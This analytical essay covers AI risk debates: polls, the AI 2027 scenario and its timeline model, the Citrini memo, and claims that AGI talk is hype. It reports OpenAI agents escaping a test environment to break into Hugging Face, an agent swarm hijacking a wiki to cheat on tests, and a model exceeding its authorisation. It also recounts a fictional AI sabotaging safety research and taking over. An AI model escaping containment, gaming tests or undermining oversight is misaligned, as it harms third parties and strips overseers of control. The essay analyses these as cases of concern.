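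But Coxon's example was real. In July, OpenAI agents had left a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face. LBC also says that Reuters reported, just before Coxon's posts, that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a communally edited German website earlier in the year and used it to cheat in tests. Someone who became more worried about AI that summer could have been responding to these events rather than to a story about the future.

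The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a less dramatic account of the July break-in. She blames OpenAI's poor security, because the usual safeguards against hacking were off and engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball adds that the operators could have switched the model off at any time "had they been paying attention". Both explanations hold people responsible, rather than a machine that has "gone rogue". There is still reason for concern, because the agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, and a safeguard that depends on people paying attention will sometimes fail.

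The incidents are strong evidence that AI agents can do serious damage without being told to, but much weaker evidence of an extinction risk. Coxon himself told CNN that current models pose no such risk because they aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people at that level. He fears later systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them.

### Polls before and after

Polls that repeated an earlier question found little change in opinion, despite the attention to AI risk. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. Although 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, compared with 36% in August. A three-point difference could easily be chance in samples of this size. Quinnipiac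 found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

Neither question was about extinction, and a person can become more afraid of a distant catastrophe without changing their view of AI in daily life. Differences in wording could account for much of the 28-point gap between the 45% whom YouGov found concerned about the end of the human race in April and Quinnipiac's 73% in September. YouGov could check whether concern rose by asking its own question again. Even if it had risen, the cause would be hard to identify, because Coxon's posts, the news about OpenAI's agents and Amodei's call for slower development all reached the public within a few weeks.

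## What happens when a forecast is written as a story?

When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to human extinction, he had only a few sentences to answer. A far longer answer had been online since April 2025 in *AI 2027*, written by five people at the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit. *AI 2027* describes month by month how a company could build superintelligence by the end of 2027, and how that superintelligence could later kill everyone. In February 2026 an investment newsletter used the same technique to describe an economic collapse, and the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 800 points on the next trading day. The newsletter's writers said they were not making a prediction, while the AI Futures Project said its goal was "predictive accuracy", a difference that a reader absorbed in either story can easily forget.

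### The plot of *AI 2027*

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses on building AI to speed up AI research. Its agents are clumsy in 2025, but by early 2026 they make the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster. In January 2027 a model called Agent-2 triples that progress, and in February China steals it. In March OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which codes better than any engineer, and runs 200,000 copies of it. In July the company announces that it has achieved AGI and sells a cheaper version to the public.

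By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person and has goals that its makers did not intend. It plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to OpenBrain. Researchers become suspicious when they add random noise to Agent-4 and it gets better at some safety research, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage that work. A whistleblower gives the researchers' memo to The New York Times. In October, a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is two months behind.

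From here the story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing, the government deploys the AI throughout the military and industry, and in 2030 the AI kills humanity with a biological weapon. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and switches to a design whose reasoning people can read. In the AI Futures Project's summary, the resulting superintelligence obeys a small committee, which uses its power "in a way that is largely good for the world". The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed more plausible.

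### Why they wrote a story

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, left OpenAI in 2024. In 2021 he had published a shorter scenario covering the years to 2026. He correctly predicted American limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, but he also expected a wave of AI propaganda that did not come. Scott Alexander, who joined the project as a volunteer, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then took it back in the next line and listed the mistakes. The success of the 2021 scenario is a reason to take the new one more seriously, but it is only one success, and people looked back at it because it had gone well.

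Eli Lifland, another author, told Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that many people talked about an AI takeover without working out what it would look like. The team wanted to give critics something specific to disagree with. They wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and when they reached the end they threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and took comments from over 100 readers.

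Lifland also wanted to reach a wide audience. He told Filan that a scenario "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, and that people are more likely to read it to the end. Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. An engaging style is not evidence for what the scenario describes, but Lifland thinks it contributed a great deal to the scenario's success. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks, and Vice President JD Vance reportedly read the scenario.

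*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) introduces its story by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all predicted AGI within five years, and calls it "a grave mistake" to dismiss this as just hype. Those predictions are weak support, as company leaders' predictions generally are. The forecasting models behind *AI 2027* are a better reason to take its dates seriously.

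### The model behind the dates

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder". With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

One of their methods extends METR's time horizon into the future. They use the horizon at 80% success, which was 15 minutes for the best model in March 2025, and assume that it doubles every 4.5 months at first. They give roughly equal chances to a steady doubling time and to one that shrinks by 10% with every doubling, and a 10% chance to a trend that slows down.

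With a steady trend, n doublings take 4.5 × n months. With shrinking doubling times they take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

Jurkovic thinks a superhuman coder needs a horizon of about a month and a half of working time, or 250 hours. That is 1,000 times the starting point, or about ten doublings. The steady trend reaches it after 45 months, in December 2028, and the accelerating trend after 29 months, in August 2027. Lifland sets the threshold at ten years of working time, because he thinks METR's tasks and human timings make AI look more capable than it would be at a company's real work. With his threshold, the steady trend gives April 2031 and the accelerating trend April 2028. The full simulation draws most of these numbers from wide ranges. It also assumes that AI will speed up its own development, which makes the dates earlier.

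Their other method starts when AI masters RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and adds the time needed to acquire the skills that RE-Bench does not test. At the 2024 rate of progress, Lifland allows 3 months for AI to learn to handle very large programs and 6 months for it to learn to work without outside feedback. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch, whom the project had asked for a second opinion, allow 11 and 18 months. Lifland and Jurkovic admit that they estimated most of these gaps much less rigorously than the growth in time horizons.

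In the story, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder. For each step in between, the authors estimated how long human researchers would take without AI, then shortened that time to account for the speed-up they expected from AI.

| Milestone in the story | Date | Speed of progress in algorithms, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 4 times |
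| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times |
| Superintelligence in every field | December 2027 | 2,000 times |

The scenario gives numerical estimates for recursive self-improvement and allows for bottlenecks. In September 2027, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 thinking 50 times as fast as people, but its algorithms improve only about 50 times as fast because the copies have to wait for computers to run their experiments. But each speed-up depends on the one before, so if the superhuman coder comes late or helps less than expected, every later step is delayed too.

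### A curve that reaches infinity

The writer titotal, a computational physicist, examined the model's code in 2025 and objected mainly to the accelerating curve. Because each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in December 2028, when the steady trend has completed only ten doublings.

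The starting point hardly matters. If the best model of March 2025 had a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, it would be useless and would need about 46 doublings to reach Jurkovic's threshold, but on the accelerating curve it would get there only 15 months later than the real model. When a Reddit user made the same change in the full simulation, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

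One argument for some curve of this kind is that a system that could do every task at least as well as people, however long the task, would have no finite time horizon, and a steady exponential never reaches that point. But this argument doesn't establish when the horizon becomes infinite. In the model, the starting doubling time and the 10% reduction determine that date. The published version treated the 10% as certain and gave little reason for choosing it.

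Lifland and Jurkovic gave two main reasons to expect acceleration. The doubling time METR measured was seven months over the whole period but only 3.5 months since 2024, and for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. But titotal thought there were too few recent data points to support this particular curve, and that long tasks may be especially hard for AI because its training data contain far fewer worked examples of them.

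Lifland checked titotal's article for factual errors before publication. He agreed with some of the criticisms, promised to remove an argument that supported the opposite conclusion, and treated the 10% as uncertain in a new version of the model. His updates made the model's median dates about two years later. He still disagreed about method, and titotal thought most of the objections still applied to the new version. In December 2025 the project replaced a graph on its website because it had drawn the original curve incorrectly.

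The criticism is right about how much the model adds. A reader who sees a simulation with thousands of runs may think the date came from data, when it depends heavily on an assumption about the shape of a curve. But the criticism does not show that the date is wrong. Without any acceleration, the trend still reaches Jurkovic's threshold in late 2028, 16 months later than with it.

### How likely did the authors think it was?

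The authors gave no probability for the story as a whole, but they published forecasts of when the superhuman coder would arrive. In the story, it arrives in March 2027. The table gives each forecaster's median year, with an 80% interval in brackets.

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons, April 2025 | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | None |
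| Time horizons, May 2025 | 2029 (2026 to 2052) | None | None |
| RE-Bench and gaps, April 2025 | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| RE-Bench and gaps, May 2025 | 2030 (2026 to 2095) | None | None |
| Everything considered, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Even in the month of publication, everyone's median forecast, all things considered, was later than the story's date. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, which explains its later dates, FutureSearch warns that forecasting within a model makes it hard to consider every factor. Kokotajlo's median for the rapid takeoff had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. Alexander explained that they kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year, and because "it would be annoying to change". He suggested treating the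 story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a one in five chance of things moving at least that quickly.

Writing the forecast as a story made its main date harder to correct than a date in a spreadsheet, which a forecaster can change in seconds. Lifland told Filan that moving the takeoff to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, so the team made few changes of that kind.

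The website presented the scenario as the authors' "best guess" and gave the later medians in a footnote. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the introduction saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". The most likely year can still have a low probability. For example, if someone gives 2027 a 15% chance and no other year more than 12%, 2027 is the most likely year, but the event will probably happen in a different year.

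Lifland put the chance that AI systems would develop the specific goals they have in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%. If the speed has a 20% chance and is unrelated to the goals, the chance of both is 2% to 4%, and including the theft by China or the leaked memo would lower it further. Lifland thinks a catastrophe is much more likely than this particular version of it, because AI systems with many other unintended goals would also end up in control.

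He also gave Filan a good reason for not choosing the most likely event at every step. Suppose each month has a 3% chance of something extraordinary. In any given month, the best guess is that nothing extraordinary happens, but over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, the chance of at least one extraordinary event is 63%. A story made only of best guesses would be calmer than the real world is likely to be. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few strange events, and he knew that critics would attack any they included.

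### How the predictions have held up

The authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the story, a figure they have since revised. At that pace, the superhuman coder would arrive around March 2028 instead of March 2027.

Their forecasts moved in both directions. In July 2025 they pushed their median back by a year and a half, and in December they wrote that events suggested a slower path to automated AI research. In April 2026 they wrote that improvements in AI programming tools had brought the pace closer to the original story. They updated again in August, when they were also using AI companies' revenue and estimates of how much more productive AI makes a researcher. People who respond to evidence should change their forecasts like this, but the story most readers know still has its dates from April 2025.

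METR's results since then give the forecast mixed support. In May 2026, METR's chart showed Claude Mythos Preview with an 80% horizon of about four hours. The horizon had doubled four times from 15 minutes in about 14 months, slightly faster than on either version of Lifland and Jurkovic's curve before any speed-up from AI. But the authors illustrated the story with a much steeper curve, on which AI systems could, by March 2027, complete software tasks that take a person years, with 80% reliability. Getting from four hours to even one working year would take nine more doublings in ten months, or one about every five weeks, which is faster than any growth METR has measured.

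The story's forecast of research speed has been more accurate. In the story, OpenBrain's older model doubles the company's pace of algorithmic progress at the start of 2027. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as a year before, mostly because of AI. The figures are not directly comparable, since the story compares OpenBrain with a company that has no AI and counts only algorithms. Still, the story predicted a marked speed-up by about this time, which anyone who thought AI would be no help with AI research would not have expected.

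The predictions for 2025 and 2026 were also the easier ones. The authors say they based those years largely on existing trends, and that their uncertainty grows a great deal once AI starts to speed up research. They thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower. An accurate account of 2026 would therefore be only modest evidence for the later parts of the story.

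### A memo from June 2028

Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, by James van Geelen and Alap Shah, in February 2026. It is written as a financial memo from June 2028, looking back on a disaster in which American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak. Van Geelen and Shah called it a thought exercise and said it was a scenario, not a prediction.

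In the memo, companies replace software engineers, financial advisers and managers with AI agents, and spend the savings on more AI, which replaces more workers. Delivery companies such as DoorDash lose their profits because AI makes it easy to start a rival app. Well-paid people who lose their jobs stop spending and fall behind on their mortgages. Software companies lose customers and default on their loans. Output keeps growing, but the money goes to the owners of computers and never reaches consumers, which the memo calls "Ghost GDP".

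Writing in the past tense made the memo's predictions seem more credible. If a forecaster says that unemployment will reach 10.2%, readers may ask how anyone could know that. They are less likely to ask when a narrator in 2028 reports the figure, because it seems to be a published government statistic. Such a precise figure makes the story more vivid, but it also makes the claim less likely to be true, since unemployment could rise badly without reaching exactly that number.

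Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, had used a similar effect less than two weeks earlier. In *Something Big Is Happening*, an essay reportedly viewed more than 80 million times, he compared the moment to February 2020, just before the COVID pandemic reached most Americans. Readers know what happened next, so the comparison suggests how the AI story will end without any argument that events will follow the same course. Shumer also described his own experience with new models, which is a kind of evidence. He urged people to start using AI tools, and critics replied that he sounded like a salesman.

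### Did an essay move the stock market?

Citrini's memo came out over a weekend, and on Monday the Dow fell 800 points. Press reports linked the memo to falls in the shares of large technology and financial companies. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman thinks the memo may have played a part, though he cautions that it is always hard to know why markets move on a given day.

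Other news could also have lowered the Dow that Monday. The Supreme Court had just ruled most of President Trump's tariffs illegal, Trump had responded with new ones, and the European Union had suspended work on its trade deal with the United States. Investors were also worried that Trump would attack Iran. Attributing the fall to the memo would require knowing what the Dow would have done that day without it. The markets were closed when the memo appeared, so nobody could see how prices moved in the minutes afterwards.

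Comparing companies would help a little, because tariffs would be a poor explanation if shares in the firms named in the memo had fallen much further than shares in similar firms it left out. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *People are getting fake news on their phones*, reports that software companies had already lost about $2 trillion in value over the preceding weeks, after Anthropic released new features for Claude. Investors already nervous about AI might have both passed the memo around and sold their shares. The memo could then have spread because of the fear that was pushing prices down, and added little to that fear.

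The memo may still have had an effect. Investors can reasonably sell when an argument draws their attention to a risk they had missed, even if it contains no new facts. Some may also have sold without believing the memo, because they expected others to believe it. A falling price therefore doesn't measure how many readers took the scenario for a forecast. Overall losses were also modest, with the S&P 500 down less than 2% over the month.

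Krugman compares the memo with Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion as live news. He says thousands of Americans panicked, primed by an economic relapse and the approach of war in Europe. Media historians have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic. This makes the comparison more apt than Krugman intended, because the claim that a story caused a panic is itself a memorable story, which people may repeat without checking how large the effect was.

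### The economists' objections

Economists attacked the memo's reasoning more than its view of AI. The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal by Frank Flight, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Flight pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year and that daily use of AI at work was stable. These figures are evidence against a collapse having already begun, but they are weaker evidence about 2028, because the memo describes a crisis that accelerates later.

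Flight's argument about costs applies later, when companies try to replace office workers on a large scale. Doing so would take far more computing power than they now use, and the extra demand would raise its price. Companies would have no reason to automate a task that costs more to do with computers than with people. That would slow the spiral, though how much depends on how quickly computing gets cheaper.

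The most serious objection is to "Ghost GDP". In national accounts, everything an economy produces has a buyer, so

output = consumption + investment + government spending + net exports.

If output rises while consumption collapses, other spending must rise by more than consumption falls. Robert Armstrong of the Financial Times made this point and added that companies would not keep investing if they expected nobody to buy what they made. The economist Tyler Cowen argued that prices would fall until most people could afford much of what AI produced. According to Flight, the memo's scenario works only if workers' income collapses and the owners of AI spend none of their profits.

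Krugman found one way that AI could cause a recession. If the people and companies who lose from AI have large debts, they might cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. Van Geelen and Shah seem to have had this in mind, since much of their story is about mortgages and business loans. Krugman sees no evidence that the losers would have enough debt for this to happen.

Even if the objections are correct, they don't show that workers would be fine. The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky reminded Armstrong of the "Engels' pause", a period during the Industrial Revolution when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. The accounting rules out a boom in output that nobody buys, but it doesn't rule out a less dramatic and perhaps more likely outcome, in which total spending holds up while millions of people are worse off.

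### What scenarios are good for

A scenario can be useful even if it never comes true. A bank could take the memo's figures and test whether it would survive 10.2% unemployment and a 38% fall in share prices. To run this stress test, the bank needs to believe only that the situation is possible and serious enough to prepare for. Lenders also usually regard people with high salaries as safe borrowers, but in the memo's story those people lose their jobs. Whatever it thinks of "Ghost GDP", a bank that had never considered this could check how many of its mortgages depend on such salaries.

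Writing a scenario can also teach its writers something. Lifland told Filan that the team tried for some time to write a hopeful ending in which people had years, not months, to make AI safe, but could not find a believable way for the United States and China to agree to wait. In the published slowdown ending, people therefore have only a few months to solve the problem and need luck to succeed. The team's difficulty is some evidence against an easy solution, although it may also reflect what these five writers could imagine.

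In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*. It describes what its authors think governments should do, whereas they had said that neither ending of *AI 2027* was a recommendation. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that they propose a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast on the plan, explain that superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade. Even so, the economy doubles roughly every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. The authors could be right to recommend this future even if they thought it very unlikely, so calling it improbable does not rebut their recommendation.

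### How a scenario becomes a prediction

Scenarios easily lose their label as people pass them on. Lichtenberg worried that Citrini's memo "risked mutating into fact" as it passed between investors' phones, and his own headline called such material "fake news", although the memo was clearly labelled as a scenario. When the *AI 2027* team lengthened its forecasts, the business magazine Inc. ran a headline saying that an AI expert had "predicted AI would end humanity in 2027". The story has two endings, and humanity dies in only one of them, in 2030. The team thought even the earlier steps would probably take longer than in the story.

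The authors share some of the blame because they put a single year in the title, described the story as a best guess, and surrounded it with charts. The simulation concerned the arrival of a superhuman coder, not a stolen model or a committee vote, but a reader who sees its results next to a detailed plot may assume that it supports the plot. Lifland says that the timelines and takeoff forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning, and that the team did not work out the numbers first and then copy them into the story.

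Later events can also seem to confirm a story when they merely resemble it. In *AI 2027*, a worried insider alerts the press in October 2027, and someone who remembered this when Coxon resigned in September 2026 might have thought the story was coming true early. But so many people at Anthropic fear AI that such a resignation was likely anyway. In the story, OpenBrain announces AGI in July 2027, ten months after Brockman and Huang made their own announcements. But OpenBrain does so after an AI system has taken over its coding, whereas OpenAI's agents, by the company's own count, still failed most of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October 2026.

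## Is AGI talk a sales story?

In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain announces AGI and starts selling it in the same month. Many critics think talk of AGI is also part of real companies' sales pitch. Several of their arguments could be sound even if AGI is close, because they concern how the talk benefits the companies.

### Conspiracy theories and myths

In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Heaven (2025) likens belief in AGI to belief in a conspiracy theory. He says it involves magical thinking, a search for hidden truths and a longing for transcendence. He also argues that this belief benefits technology companies and draws money and talent away from more tangible problems.

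The comparison fits some of what people in the industry have said and done. Company leaders ask for faith in models that outsiders can't see, and a prediction without a deadline can't be proved wrong. Hanna and Bender mention that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used to lead chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office. But people can hold a true belief in a cultish way, so the chanting is much better evidence about OpenAI's culture than about its models. Outsiders such as METR and Epoch can also test the models that companies release, a kind of check that conspiracy theories usually lack.

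Hanna and Bender call AGI a myth, and their main argument is that the promise of AGI lets powerful people avoid present problems. Eric Schmidt, Google's former CEO, has said we shouldn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Hanna and Bender also think the promise helped motivate Stargate, a huge computing project that President Trump endorsed, and a bill passed by the House of Representatives that would have stopped American states from regulating AI for ten years.

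Schmidt's argument is bad even if AGI is coming, because AGI would have to arrive in time and governments would have to act on its advice. So Hanna and Bender can be right about how people use the promise of AGI without having shown that the promise is false. Against the promise itself, they describe chatbots as programs that are good at one thing, predicting words from other words. Developers do first train a model to predict words, but that is a poor guide to what the finished model can do. Such programs have since solved FrontierMath's hardest problems.

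### How a promise attracts money

Sociologists of expectations study how promises about a future technology change what people do now. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) draws on two of them, Jens Beckert and Harro van Lente. Beckert argues that when investors cannot calculate the future, they act on imagined futures, which he calls "fictional expectations". Van Lente argues that expectations can strengthen themselves, because once enough people share one, it guides investment and research.

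A founder might describe a machine that doesn't exist yet, and investors who like the description might pay for chips and researchers. The researchers would build better models, making the description more believable, and rivals who fear missing out would then spend money too. In OpenAI's case, a 2020 research paper suggested that larger models would perform better, and ChatGPT's success made the idea more convincing. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, and in April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion.

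AI researchers have made such promises from the start. The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a proposal for a 1956 summer project, and Bender considers it a marketing term even then. John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label that would tie together very different problems, appeal to funders, and separate their work from the neighbouring field of cybernetics.

A promise can make itself more likely to come true and still be exaggerated. Suppose AGI would have a 10% chance of arriving by 2040 if investors ignored it, and that their confidence raises the chance by paying for research. If b is the probability they give it, the real probability might be

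p = 0.10 + 0.20b.

Investors who are 80% confident then raise the chance from 10% to 26%, which more than doubles it but leaves it far below what they believe. Their belief matches the resulting chance only when both are 12.5%. The figures are invented, and the 0.20 should be smaller if AGI depends on a new idea that money can't buy.

Heavy investment in AI doesn't show that investors expect AGI. Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies knowing that many will fail. If a dollar has a 5% chance of becoming $40 and is otherwise lost, it returns $2 on average, so a fund can sensibly invest in a company that promises AGI even if it expects the company to fail. According to Belsunces Gonçalves, venture capitalists openly encourage founders to overpromise.

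### Hype without a product

Ordinary hype often grows around a new product and fades when the product disappoints. Belsunces Gonçalves uses "deep hype" for a kind that lasts much longer, because it rests on a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time, which nobody can check now. Deep hype can grow without a finished product as long as there is uncertainty. He finds uncertainty about what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money, and also about how it would affect government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics.

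A promise is more likely to survive disappointment if it is vague. People would have noticed if insulin had failed, because it has a narrow purpose. Investors with different hopes can all support a company that promises AGI, and the company can change what it means by the term after a disappointment. This is a good explanation of why talk of AGI recovered so quickly from the flat reception of GPT-5.

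It is much weaker as an argument that AGI is far away. People promoting a general technology that was about to work would probably also disagree about its uses, value and arrival date. To show that deep hype is a sign of an empty promise, Belsunces Gonçalves would have to compare AGI with vague promises that came true, but he studied only statements and documents from AGI's leading figures. He also first calls AGI's feasibility controversial, then later calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", which assumes the answer to the question in dispute.

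Deep hype describes Altman's prediction of superintelligence in a "few thousand days" well. It describes OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 less well, because the company will have to say in less than two years whether it has succeeded, even if it judges the result itself.

### When a warning sounds like an advertisement

Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts exaggerated claims about a technology's power. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* explains an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Mark Zuckerberg tells investors that Meta's technology is amazingly good at making people buy things, which Doctorow mocks as a "mind-control ray". A critic who warns the public that Meta can control minds is repeating Zuckerberg's sales pitch.

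The same suspicion applies to warnings about AI, since a machine that could kill everyone would have to be very powerful. *Why fears over an AI apocalypse could do India good*, a column in Mint, says that disruptive technologies come with one sales pitch promising paradise and another promising apocalypse, and that AI "has been able to sell both". *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick*, a column in The Indian Express, applies the argument to the July break-in at Hugging Face. It argues that words such as "agents" and "message board" make statistical programs sound like people and so exaggerate what they can do.

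But danger isn't always a selling point. Advertisers would happily pay for a machine that controlled shoppers' minds, so in Meta's case critics fear the product itself. Warnings that AI is powerful may attract investors, but few customers want a program that ignores its instructions, so a warning that AI's makers can't control it describes a defect.

The columnist's objection to the vocabulary is reasonable, but whatever words are used, programs left a test environment and attacked another company's computers. According to the column, Hugging Face contained the breach and OpenAI acknowledged the incident much later. If OpenAI had wanted to use the attack as advertising, it would have had a reason to announce it first. This warning isn't criti-hype, because it rests on damage to another company rather than on a company's unsupported boast.

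Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, thinks most people who warn that AGI is near mean well but have sped up what they wanted to slow down. He argues that by insisting language models were about to change the world, they gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that the models were critical to the nation's survival. When Amodei resisted the use of Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and for drones without human control, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, responded aggressively, and Marcus suggests that the hype was part of the reason. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly claims that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

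The word "superintelligence" has had a similar history. In 2014, Bostrom used it as the title of a book about its dangers. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, and proposed using that name instead of artificial intelligence. Sinha thinks both the panic and the utopian promises rely on misleading metaphors that derail lawmaking.

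Still, governments wanted powerful weapons and surveillance long before anyone warned them about AGI, and ChatGPT gave them a reason to take AI seriously apart from the warnings. Marcus would need to show what the Pentagon would have done without the warnings, and his "perhaps" suggests that he knows this. Even if the warnings did backfire as he suggests, they could still be true.

Marcus bases his doubts about AGI itself on separate evidence. In the summer of 2025 he listed the failings of language models, including mistakes in telling the time, counting letters and following the rules of chess. He wrote that expecting all of these problems to be solved in 24 to 36 months "beggars belief". The deadline for that prediction passes by the middle of 2028.

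### What a financial interest proves

A speaker's interest in a claim makes their word weaker evidence for it, because they might have said the same thing even if it were false. But that interest doesn't make the claim false. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, and houses still burn down. If Huang would announce AGI whether or not it had arrived, his announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should neither raise nor lower a listener's estimate of the probability that it has.

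People's financial interests are also a poor guide to what they say about AI. Belsunces Gonçalves describes Altman warning the US Senate about AGI's dangers in 2023, while the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel opposed regulation or were sceptical of it. Andreessen has written that slowing AI down will lead to preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". If predicting doom were simply good for business, we would expect more people with money in AI to do it.

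The worries also predate OpenAI and Anthropic, though the companies could still have found them useful. Good wrote about an intelligence explosion in 1965, half a century before OpenAI was founded, and Bostrom had published on the motives of superintelligent machines by 2012. AI salesmanship is also older than the companies, as Bender's account of 1956 shows.

Many people who voice these worries have nothing obvious to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and Coxon left Anthropic before he was due any shares. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the industry has cultivated a myth of its own genius, but that its leaders now seem to believe it, so he is accusing them of error more than fraud. People without shares may still want attention, donations or book sales, but sceptics sell books too. Hanna and Bender recommend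 theirs, *The AI Con*, at the end of their article, which is no reason to discount their arguments.

### What OpenAI's pauses show

Stopping work can cost a company much more than issuing a warning. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training in August and a longer delay to its largest planned training run. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that in September the company stopped other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

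These decisions count against the idea that OpenAI's talk of danger is only marketing. A company that used fear as advertising would lose less by continuing to warn people while it trained and sold its models as usual. The competitive harm that Altman and Brockman claimed is their own assessment, but losing weeks in a race is plainly a setback.

But the pauses have other possible explanations besides sincerity. After its agents broke into another company, OpenAI had reason to fear lawsuits and investigations. A model that exceeds its authority is also a faulty product, which any careful company might hold back. Above all, the pauses were a response to agents that were already breaking rules, so someone who thought AGI was fifty years away could have ordered every one of them. They are therefore evidence about OpenAI's motives, but hardly any evidence about AGI.

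Critics reply that caution can also benefit large companies. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, who finds it suspicious that the people predicting superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it. He fears that the public has conceded the future to a small group of technologists. Regulation could strengthen that group because much of the cost of compliance is the same for companies of any size. A $20 million safety audit would take 0.1% of annual revenue at a company earning $20 billion, but all of it at a start-up earning $20 million.

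This is a good reason to be suspicious when an established company asks for rules. It applies less to a company that pauses on its own, because a rule also binds competitors, while a pause gives them time to catch up. OpenAI's pauses are therefore better evidence of sincerity than Altman's appearance before the Senate. A rule can also favor large companies and still be necessary. For example, large firms can afford drug trials more easily than small ones, but patients still need those trials.

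Like a conspiracy theory, the argument can also become impossible to disprove. If a critic treats promises, warnings, requests for regulation and pauses all as marketing, nothing a company does could count against the argument.

### Marketing, sincere error and insight

Someone who makes a claim about AGI may be selling something, whether or not the claim is true, and someone who makes a false claim may just be wrong. The table compares three simple cases.

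| Observation | If the claim is marketing | If it is a sincere mistake | If it is a sincere insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages match public statements | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |
| The speaker gives up money because of the claim | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |
| The claim changes with the audience | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Outsiders with full access confirm the claim | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
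| The speaker's dated predictions keep coming true | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |

Resignations, pauses and leaked emails can reveal when talk of AGI is marketing, but not whether someone who sincerely believes it is right. Judging that requires evidence about the AI systems. METR's examination of Anthropic is a start, despite the redactions.

Real cases are often mixed. Belsunces Gonçalves points out that Altman sometimes plays down AGI's effects and at other times assures investors of returns once it exists. These statements are compatible, since a technology can make money without transforming the world, though it can seem that he is changing his claim to suit the audience.

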